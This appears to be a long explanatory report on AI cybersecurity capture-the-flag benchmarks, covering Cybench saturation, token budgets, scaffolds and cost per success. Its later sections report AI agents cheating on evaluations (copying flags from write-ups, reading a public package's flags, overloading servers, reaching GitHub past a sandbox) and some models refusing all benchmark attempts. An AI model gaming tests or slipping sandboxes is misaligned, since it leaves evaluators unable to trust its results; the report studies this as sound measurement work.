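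Even 8% is optimistic, since it assumes the challenges are independent. Of Cybench's 40 challenges, 16 are cryptography puzzles and 17 come from one company's contest. A model that can solve one challenge in either group probably has a better chance of solving the others in that group, so the suite provides less information than 40 unrelated tasks would.

Small differences near the ceiling can matter. On a 40-challenge test, a model that fails 1% of tasks and one that fails 4% would differ by about one challenge on average. In a chain of 30 steps with the same failure rates, where each step had to succeed on the first try, the better model would finish 74% of the time and the other 29%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the practical gap would be smaller. But an evaluator would need roughly 400 independent tasks for each model, twice as many as NYU CTF Bench contains, to have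 an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 4% failure rates at the usual 5% significance level.

Comparing two models challenge by challenge on the same tasks helps somewhat, because it cancels out some of the chance variation in which tasks were chosen. It cannot help when both models have solved every challenge.

### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

When Zhang and colleagues released Cybench in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score, solving 7 of 40 challenges (17.5%). GPT-4o followed with 12.5%, and Llama 3 70B Chat came last of the eight models with 5%. Zhang and colleagues described the overlap between solved challenges and training data as minimal for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2024, o1 reached a pass@1 of 34.5% in the joint American and British test.

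Irregular reports that scores stayed flat through late 2024, with most models below 25%, and rose sharply in the second half of 2025. It puts the top score at 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025.

The later results come mainly from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which the company reports its tests of each new model. Anthropic never ran all 40 challenges for these cards, and it ran fewer each time it revised its set-up. It blamed infrastructure problems and, in the earlier cards, lack of time.

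| System card | Challenges run | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 39 | 0.60 | 0.82 | | | |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 37 | 0.60 | 0.79 | | 0.93 | |
| Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | 37 | | | 0.90 | 0.93 | |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 35 | | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All figures are pass@1. The April values for the three older models come from a Cybench summary by the GitHub user hugobowne, which transcribes the chart in the Mythos Preview card.

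Opus 4.6 therefore has two different pass@1 scores, 0.93 and 1.00. In the April card, Anthropic warns that its numbers may not match earlier ones because it had found that the grader marked some successful submissions as wrong. Anthropic also dropped two of the 37 challenges, but that cannot explain the whole rise. Opus 4.6 had solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts, so removing even its two worst would have raised the score only to about 0.98. If Anthropic used the same runs, the rest of the rise must come from the grading.

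Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.79 when the number of challenges went from 39 to 37. Even dropping two challenges that the model always solved would have lowered the score only to about 0.81, so Anthropic must also have changed something else, such as which other challenges it included or the runs themselves. Differences of two or three points between cards are therefore too unreliable to interpret as progress.

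The grading errors show how easily a fault in a test can be mistaken for a limit of the models. In February, Opus 4.6 seemed to have failed 7% of its attempts. By April, most of those attempts, perhaps all of them, had turned out to be successful.

Opus 4.6's scores can also cause confusion because it reached 100% by two measures. AI World, a website, reports that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on pass@30 and that Mythos Preview then did so at the first attempt. That matches the cards Anthropic first published, which listed a pass@1 of 0.93 and a pass@30 of 100% for Opus 4.6. After the corrections, the two models also tie on pass@1.

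Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in the Opus 4.6 card, 18 months after the suite came out, because the model succeeded on nearly every attempt. The Sonnet 4.6 card also calls the suite saturated and reports a pass@1 of 0.90 and a pass@30 of 100%. In April, Anthropic wrote that the suite was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the February verdict was a little early. The two best models had similar published scores, but these were 7 and 10 points below the ceiling, and Anthropic compared only its own models. The April scores are harder to dispute because two models had solved everything, so a stronger model from any company could at best tie with them.

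Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solved 45 of the 49 challenges in the company's wider collection at least once in 30 attempts (pass@30), missing two in cryptography and two in binary exploitation. The next card gives the same counts for Sonnet 4.6. The 49 include the Cybench challenges, all of which both models had solved at least once, so the four failures must be among the harder challenges that Anthropic had commissioned. The equal scores and four unsolved challenges are thin evidence of stagnation, because pass@30 hides differences in reliability and the grading errors could have affected these challenges too.

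A saturated suite can no longer rule out dangerous hacking ability, which was one of its main uses. Anthropic calls its binary-exploitation challenges "effective rule-out evaluations", meaning that a model that fails them is unlikely to be able to carry out an attack on its own or give an expert much help. A perfect score does not show how dangerous a model is. When Anthropic summarised the cyber results of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it named ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, but not Cybench.

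### AISI's lower tiers and other collections

AISI has the longest record on easier challenges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) charts success in AISI's technical non-expert and apprentice tiers for models from GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2022) to Mythos Preview. Every model had a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but the number of attempts at each challenge fell from ten to five starting with GPT-5. AISI wrote in its trends report that models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and 50% on average by late 2025.

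An average of 50% is far from saturation, but the strongest models improved quickly after that. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, so it can presumably solve nearly everything in the two lowest tiers. The tiers were tested under different conditions, though. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for the practitioner and expert tiers, 20 times the allowance for the lower ones, so a model could run out of tokens on an apprentice task that it would otherwise finish.

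Scores rose just as steeply on other collections. Palisade Research had already reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, the high-school suite, in 2024. RAND gave Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the challenges from its study of people using 2025 chatbots, and the models solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. The harder challenges, which about a year earlier had been too difficult to distinguish between the study's participants, were now too easy to distinguish between the models.

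It is harder to say when OpenAI's high-school and collegiate sets stopped being useful, because outsiders could not run other companies' models on the unreleased challenges.

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks to find which features protect against saturation. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks more likely to be saturated. Capture-the-flag suites are small by comparison, since each challenge needs a working target and a verified solution. Keeping the tasks secret made no measurable difference, but only 4 of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, though Cybench, whose challenges experts wrote for professionals, lasted only 18 months.

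### NYU CTF Bench has not saturated

NYU CTF Bench appears further from saturation than Cybench in the best available results, although it is usually labelled easier because its challenges come from a university competition. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) compares ten models from seven companies on all 200 challenges. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most, 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. Opus 4.5 had scored 82% on Anthropic's version of Cybench.

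The 7-point gap between the two top-scoring models is about 1.4 standard errors if the 200 tasks are independent, so it is weak evidence that Opus 4.5 is better. But both are far below 100%, so stronger models could still score much higher on the suite.

One reason for the lower scores is that "university-level" describes the intended contestants, who compete in teams over a weekend or longer and do not expect to solve everything. Peters describes many of the tasks as "genuinely difficult even for experts". NYU CTF Bench also has a larger share of reverse engineering and binary exploitation challenges, at 45% compared with 20% in Cybench. Two of the four challenges that Opus 4.6 failed to solve in Anthropic's collection were in binary exploitation.

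The set-up may also have held the models back. The study's agents ran on D-CIPHER, which divides the work among several agents, while Anthropic used its own tools. Moving the agents from an ordinary Ubuntu system to Kali Linux, with more than 100 security tools installed, raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking* notes that its scores partly reflect how well each model works with the tools. An agent built around Opus 4.5 might do better, and newer models almost certainly would, so 59% is a poor estimate of what the strongest models of late 2026 could score.

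### DeepRed, a test that models seemed to fail

In April 2026, the month Anthropic published Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag challenges appeared to show that agents were still weak. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepRed, a suite of ten challenges on full virtual machines. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, whereas a container shares the core of its host's operating system. The agent gets a Kali Linux machine, the target's network address and a web search that filters out published solutions. It usually has to find a way into the target and then gain root access, which is full control of the target.

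Because agents rarely captured the final flag, Al-Kaswan and colleagues divided each of their ten challenges into checkpoints, such as finding a password or opening a first session on the target. One language model summarised the log of each run, and another decided which checkpoints the agent had passed. The researchers tested ten models three times on each challenge. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, followed by MiniMax-M1 with 22%. The weakest model, Nemotron-3 Nano, completed 5%. No agent had captured a final flag in preliminary tests, so the results might have been close to zero under Cybench's all-or-nothing scoring.

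DeepRed also shows the weakness of the saturation index. The suite's five best scores range from 20% to 35%, yet with ten challenges and the default settings, the index is 0.83, in the "high" band. The top models are hard to separate statistically, but they are far below the maximum score, so the suite is not saturated in the ordinary sense. The results show stagnation, at least among the ten models in the study.

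Agents scored low even though Al-Kaswan and colleagues deliberately chose challenges of low to moderate difficulty for people and put 20 harder ones aside for later. The challenges have more stages than a typical puzzle, and the agent starts without source code. Agents did best on machines with a familiar route, in which a flaw in a website leads to a first foothold and then to full control. They did worst where they had to search widely or notice something unusual. The length and variety of the steps seem to have made these beginner machines harder for the models tested.

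Budget is a more plausible cause, since each run stopped after 60 steps. The four best models averaged between 53 and 60 steps, so many of their runs must have ended at or near the limit. But more steps alone would probably not have helped them much, because agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, repeating failed commands or starting again. The token allowance was not small either. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an average of 31.9 million tokens per challenge. Even if that total covers all three runs, the average run used about four times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows per attempt on its easier tiers.

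The scaffold may have contributed to the aimless later steps. All ten models used smolagents, a general-purpose framework, without adjustments for individual models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues accept that some models might do better with another framework. Everything on the Kali machine persisted from one step to the next, but agents rarely saved intermediate results there, so they often repeated work. Mistakes by the automatic grader are a less likely explanation. Its agreement with human raters was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.78 between pairs of human raters.

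The choice of models probably matters most. To control costs, Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $5 for a million tokens of input or $10 for a million of output. The best performer was exactly at the output limit, and every other model was cheaper. None of the ten was a Claude model, so the study included none of the models that had reached 90% or more on Cybench. A test that leaves out the strongest models cannot show whether they would reach its ceiling. DeepRed's conclusion that current agents remain limited holds for inexpensive models in a shared scaffold.

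None of this proves that Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview would solve DeepRed. Running those models on DeepRed's ten machines with the same 60 steps would help settle the question, as would running GPT-5.1 Codex Max on Cybench in DeepRed's scaffold. If GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored far below the 82% that Opus 4.5 reached on Anthropic's version of Cybench in November 2025, the model or the scaffold would account for much of the gap. Testing the same model in a different scaffold would show which.

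## How the token budget and the agent set-up change a score

The low DeepRed scores may reflect the models, the scaffold they shared or the limit of 60 steps. Scores on other suites are ambiguous in the same way, because every test uses some scaffold and some budget. Elicitation means choosing prompts, tools and limits that bring out what a model can do. If it is poor, a low score may reflect only a badly run test or too small a budget.

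### InterCode-CTF from 29% to 95%

InterCode-CTF, the high-school suite, is an early example. In 2023, its creators' GPT-4 agent solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that an agent built on Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 (29%). In September 2024, an agent using EnIGMA, a scaffold with purpose-built interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. Three months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reported that an agent using only well-known techniques solved 81 of 85 (95%).

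The four scores come from different models and different task lists. Palisade Research excluded 12 tasks that needed unavailable internet resources, two that required the agent to look at images, and one whose flag no longer matched. If EnIGMA could not have solved those 15 tasks either, it solved 72 of the remaining 85 (85%), and Palisade's agent leads it by about 10 percentage points instead of 23.

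Palisade's own runs allow a cleaner comparison because they tested GPT-4o with two different agents. Palisade started from InterCode's original agent, which had ten turns, saw only its last five commands and their outputs, and received at most 500 characters of each output. This agent solved 26 of 85 tasks with one attempt each, and 43 (51%) with ten attempts each. Palisade's final agent, with GPT-4o in every role, solved 79 (93%) with five attempts each.

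Palisade had made many changes along the way. The agent could now see its whole history and up to 3,500 characters of each output. It ran on Kali Linux, with extra tools that the model had tried to use. Structured output forced the model's replies into a fixed format, so the scaffold could read its commands reliably. Palisade also adopted ReAct, a method in which the model writes out reasoning before each command. Its first ReAct agent completed 83% of the tasks with ten turns. The final version had 30 turns and a planning step before turn 12, and it scored best when another model, o1-preview, wrote the plan.

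To find out what each part contributed, Palisade changed one feature of the best agent at a time:

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns, not 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

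Palisade tested five changes to the scaffold separately, and the change to formatting caused the largest drop, eight tasks. Differences of two or three tasks could be chance. The five drops add up to 21 tasks, but the final agent had solved 38 more than the original one. The rest of the gain must come from features that Palisade did not remove, such as the fuller history and the written reasoning, or from overlap between features, where one partly makes up for the loss of another. Palisade considers ReAct its most important improvement.

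GPT-4o mini solved 71 tasks in the final scaffold, compared with 43 for the larger GPT-4o in the original one, although o1-preview still wrote the plans. Palisade also tried a more elaborate method that generates five possible commands at each turn and follows the most promising, but it did no better than the simpler agent.

In the early logs, agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, so some of the original agent's failures had little to do with hacking ability.

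### Fifty million tokens per attempt

The agents in Palisade's study had at most 30 turns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, AISI and Irregular allowed much longer attempts, with up to 50 million tokens on some of AISI's private challenges and up to 1,000 turns on some of Irregular's.

A budget of 50 million tokens is smaller than it sounds, because it covers what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the model rereads its memory at every turn. An agent with a memory of 100,000 tokens uses 2.5 million tokens in about 25 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long attempts the scaffold replaces older parts of the memory with a summary, a step evaluators call compaction.

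Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved by no agent with 10 million tokens but by at least one with 50 million. According to AISI, many earlier models soon stopped improving as the budget grew because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

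At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn attempts cost from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Most of the expense comes from the number of attempts. Five attempts at each of 71 challenges, at $10 each, would cost about $3,550 per model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for ten models on 71 AISI challenges. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but by a lenient definition. A model's success rate only had to be rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured between 25 and 50 million. With 355 attempts per model, two more successes in that range are enough, so a model can meet the definition with almost nothing left to gain.

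The ten models run from o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. McFadyen and colleagues define a model's reach as the fitted chance that it solves a challenge of average difficulty at least twice in five attempts. Reach rose by 49 percentage points over that year. On challenges within a model's reach, the success rate rose by 22 percentage points, and the output tokens needed for a solution fell by about three quarters. All these results come from one simple type of scaffold, so better software might raise the scores further.

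Evaluators can also divide a token budget among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on TerminalBench, a suite of command-line tasks, but not on capture-the-flag challenges. With 10 million tokens in total, ten short attempts solved 72% of the tasks at least once, compared with 66% for one long attempt. Below about 5 million tokens, the single attempt did better, because each of the ten short attempts had too few tokens to make progress.

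### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the cheapest successful attempt at each of 78 hacking challenges with the time a skilled person would need. It makes the same comparison for 211 of METR's software tasks. In both collections, the relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)<sup>*a*</sup>, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

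An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This could also explain why success rises logarithmically with the budget. If the human times in a suite are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget puts roughly the same number of additional challenges within reach. How fast scores rise with the budget would then depend on the mix of challenges as well as on the model.

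Time horizons also grow with the token budget. For the strongest models, AISI puts the 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would predict at least a 20-fold increase, so longer tasks are probably harder for models in other ways too. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite in May 2026 took experts 12 hours. AISI calculated the figure with a penalised fit, a method that discourages extreme curves and gives a finite answer even when a model rarely fails.

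The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's February estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth in a year. A trend 60% steeper than that would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year. This calculation only illustrates how much the choice of budget can matter, because the 60% figure and the February estimate cover different periods.

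AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Cost per success

A larger budget makes success more likely but failure more expensive. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes accounting for both with the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, so a success cost $224. On a challenge that involved moving between machines and using a published flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at an average of $40.18 each, so a success cost $965. Irregular argues that such challenges are practically solved, because many attackers could afford to keep trying.

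That conclusion follows from the stated costs, but those costs may be far off. A rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 attempts. If that is its source, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000.

An invented challenge with 100 attempts illustrates how the measure depends on the budget. Two attempts find the flag after spending $1, 18 after $2, 20 after $4, six after $8 and two after $16. The other 52 never find it. Each attempt ends when it succeeds or reaches the spending limit.

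| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50.00 |
| $2 | 20 | $198 | $9.90 |
| $4 | 40 | $358 | $8.95 |
| $8 | 46 | $598 | $13.00 |
| $16 | 48 | $1,030 | $21.46 |

With a $1 limit, nearly all the money goes to attempts that end too early. Raising the limit from $2 to $4 adds 20 successes for $160, or $8 each, which lowers the average cost per success from its previous $9.90. The next increase adds only six successes for $240, or $40 each, so the average rises. By then, most of the extra money goes to attempts that have taken a wrong turn or would never succeed. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in average cost on their difficult challenges.

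AISI suggests setting the budget at the lowest point of this curve to avoid overspending. This is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, since an attacker would also want to abandon hopeless attempts, but it is less suitable for finding the limits of a model's ability. In the example, the $4 limit misses eight of the 48 successes, and a challenge that a model solves only after spending $16 would look impossible.

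Irregular accepts that its measure applies best to criminals who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. For an attacker who can't risk alerting a single well-defended target, the chance of success on the first few tries matters more than the price.

### Cybench with a spending limit

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) limited agents by money instead of tokens. They ran 39 Cybench challenges three times each, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They then went back through the logs and counted any success that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

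| Model | Success within $0.80 | Success within $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

GPT-5.5 solved most challenges with few tokens and gained little from the higher limit, while Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points. Anthropic had reported 100% for the older Opus 4.6 on 35 of these challenges, and Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be worse at them. Its score was still rising near the token limit, so the small budget is the more likely reason for its lower score, perhaps along with the scaffold.

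The published cost per solved challenge for DeepSeek v4 Flash rises from $1.03 to $1.45 with the higher limit. These figures appear to include all three attempts at each challenge, since otherwise Opus 4.8's average attempt would have cost more than its limit. By Irregular's definition, the cost per success would be about a third as much, $0.34 at the lower limit and $0.48 at the higher one. The 12 extra successes cost about $1.54 each, so a limit of $0.80 was already above the one that gives this model its lowest cost per success.

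A dollar limit also favours cheaper models, which can do more work for the same money. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus 4.8. The gap between their scores might have been different if both models had been given the same number of tokens.

Safety restrictions lowered some scores even more. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. It reached 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower the second time. Still, 9.4% was clearly a poor measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

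### Fixed limits and generous ones

AISI's suite can be too easy for the strongest models at 50 million tokens and still separate them at 2.5 million, which is partly why AISI keeps the lower limit when it calculates horizons. Saturation therefore depends on the token budget as well as the suite, and an evaluator can delay it by reducing the budget. But at 2.5 million tokens, a model may fail a problem it could solve with more, so the differences between models partly reflect how efficiently they use tokens.

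Keeping the limit fixed still lets AISI compare new models with older ones. It has results for older models at 2.5 million tokens, and some of those models may no longer be available to retest. If it gave new models a larger budget, nobody could tell how much of a rise in score came from the model and how much from the budget. A tight limit also shows what someone with little money could do.

The argument for a generous token limit is strongest when a low score would reassure people. To find out whether a model could help a well-funded attacker, a government needs to test it with the budget such an attacker would have. As prices fall, that budget buys more tokens, so a fixed limit represents it less well every year. A fixed limit can also give a misleading picture of progress, as the steeper trend at 50 million tokens shows.

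Evaluators can get most of the benefits of both a large budget and comparison over time by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded. A log of a 50-million-token attempt shows whether the agent had already found the flag at 2.5 million, so one set of attempts gives a score at every smaller budget. This works if the agent doesn't know its limit, because an agent that knew it had few tokens might choose a different approach. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. Comparison over time is therefore a good reason to report the score at 2.5 million tokens, but a weak reason to stop the test there. Cost is also a weak reason to stop, at least for a government institute or a large AI company, because the test costs a few thousand dollars per model.

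It is harder to say how high the token limit should be, because AISI found that the latest models improved further with budgets above 100 million tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve new tasks.

Many published scores are reported without enough information to judge whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, system cards and leaderboards, that report results on the suites in their study. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit, and 34 did not state how many attempts the model had at each task. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent on any challenge a model never solved, because a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve it than a failure after $2.

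## Memorised solutions and rule-breaking that inflate a score

A poor scaffold or a small budget makes a score too low. A score can also be too high, because the grader checks only whether the agent has the flag, and an agent can sometimes get the flag without the skill the challenge's author meant to test. It may recall a solution from its training data, look one up on the internet during the run, or bypass the task, for example by reading the flag in a file that the evaluator forgot to remove.

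Each route needs a different remedy. Recall depends on contamination, which means that the training data included the challenge or its published solution. An evaluator can avoid it only by using challenges that the model cannot have seen. A model can look up solutions even to challenges newer than itself, but it needs internet access, which the evaluator can block. Going around the task depends on faults in the challenge or the test computers, which the evaluator has to find and fix one at a time.

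### Old challenges and private ones

After a contest, players and organisers publish write-ups that explain how to solve each challenge and often include the flag. The challenges in NYU CTF Bench date from 2017 to 2023, so many of their write-ups have been online for years. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) point out in *CTFusion* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has training data up to June 2024, late enough to include them. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated hacking tools, the developers of the EnIGMA scaffold noticed a symptom of recall. In a single reply, a model writes commands, makes up their outputs and gives a memorised flag, without running anything on the target.

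Some evaluators put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so they can later check whether the files ended up in training data. This check can't detect whether the training data included a write-up that a player posted on a personal website without the string.

Published solutions may help models less than one would expect. *AICrypto* (2025) compares models' success on 85 challenges that have official solutions online and 65 that don't. Models tended to do worse on the challenges with official solutions. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because those 85 may be harder, and players may have published their own solutions to the other 65.

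A private suite removes most of the risk that agents will recall or look up solutions, but they can still succeed without solving the task as intended. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported an example from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly US AISI). CAISI runs a partly private version of CVE-Bench, a suite in which agents must exploit catalogued flaws in real software. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent succeeded by overloading the target server instead of using the intended flaw. Private challenges can also leak, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the challenge text to the company's computers and trusting the company not to train on it.

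### Where 1,056 flags came from

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate these routes. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, a Hack The Box collection and a small suite called CTFTiny. Every model used the D-CIPHER scaffold, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

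For each attempt, their software put the agent's commands and the outputs in order and found whether the flag first came from the target, an outside source or only the model's own reasoning. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately looked for the first real attack on the target. A solve counted as genuine if the flag came from the target after such an attack, and as undemonstrated if it came from the target with no attack before it. People reviewed all 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's reasoning.

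The results, using the Claude judge and with some counts worked out from the published percentages, were:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the target, after a demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| From the target, without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| By recalling it or looking it up | 17 | 1.6% |
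| By a leak within the run, by a guess, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Reviewers attributed nine flags to recall, which leaves eight for lookup. In one InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, wrote that the challenge was well known, and gave the correct flag anyway.

To check the judges, security researchers reclassified 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated ones. A simpler check that searched for suspicious commands could not tell the two apart, since the same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and a shortcut in another. It marked 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack as suspicious, and 29.0% of the unsupported ones.

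Milner and colleagues report that the six models' scores fall by 17.4–22.6% when only demonstrated attacks count. These must be percentage points, because the 286 flags recovered without a demonstrated attack are about 20% of all attempts but 27% of all recovered flags.

This rule is strict because it also rejects the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning, which may be the skill a cryptography puzzle's author wanted to test. If those flags count as solved, the average drop is about 12 points.

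Even a 12-point correction may be too large. Some of InterCode-CTF's school-level challenges ask the player only to run a supplied file, so a correct solution contains nothing that looks like an attack. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges a real solution can resemble a shortcut. InterCode-CTF had the largest average correction, 29.8 points, compared with 11.4 on CTFTiny.

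Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, 31%, but a faulty set-up may have inflated that figure. Three of the six models recovered 36% or less of its flags, while GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 94% of attempts in the test by Kassianik and colleagues, even though that test had a lower spending limit. In one Cybench run that Milner and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target and found the organisers' published solution instead. If other targets were also unreachable, agents could not have solved those challenges honestly, which would have raised the unsupported share.

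The correction was similar for all six models, so it depends more on the suite than on the model. It still changed their order, because small corrections are enough to rearrange models with similar scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order.

### When agents have a search tool

Looking up solutions was rare in that study, but it becomes common when agents have a search tool and no rule against using it this way. Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER and ran it with three older models on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, a gain of 62 solves across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases in which an agent copied a flag or used a write-up, enough to account for the whole gain. One agent installed a public software package that contained the benchmark's flags and read the answer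 from it.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. The agents had web search, and each model tried each challenge once under each of three sets of instructions. The first set had no rule about cheating, the second required the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, and the third added a warning that any cheating would count as failure. A judge model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then checked the logs.

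Without a rule against cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. Counting only clean passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. The extreme case is GPT-5.4, which had ten passes, two of them clean.

Their own results with a rule suggest a much smaller effect. One model's run under the second set of instructions failed for technical reasons. For the other 21, the totals are:

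| Outcome, in 483 attempts | No rule | Told to solve it legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 130 | 174 |
| Passes with signs of cheating | 75 | 30 |
| All passes | 205 | 204 |

The rule removed 45 passes with signs of cheating and added 44 clean ones. GPT-5.4 went from two clean solves to nine. Claude Opus 4.8 had cheated in 11 of its 19 passes, and with the rule it solved 20 challenges, all cleanly. Models had often looked up answers they could have found themselves. A looked-up flag therefore doesn't show whether the model could solve the challenge, and counting it as a failure would be a mistake.

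A better estimate of the inflation is the pass rate without a rule minus the clean rate with one. For the same 21 models, this is 42.4% minus 36.0%, or about 6 points. With the sterner warning, the difference is about 7 points for all 22 models. Even with that warning, eight models had at least one pass with signs of cheating. The audit also cannot detect when a model has memorised a solution and carries it out on the target, so some of the clean passes may rely partly on memorised solutions.

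Earlier audits found far less cheating. In CAISI's logs, agents solved Cybench challenges by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts, all of them with o3 or GPT-5. Another audit, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs. The figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI counted only confirmed successes by cheating, as a share of all attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass that included an attempt to cheat, even if it didn't help, and they gave agents dedicated search tools.

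Evaluators sometimes try to block internet access and fail. In August 2026, the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had found that it could still reach the code-sharing site GitHub during a test. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) says the model downloaded the test suite's public files and read the solutions. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports a dispute over whether to blame the model or the set-up. In either case, a flag obtained this way is not evidence of hacking ability.

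### Altered challenges

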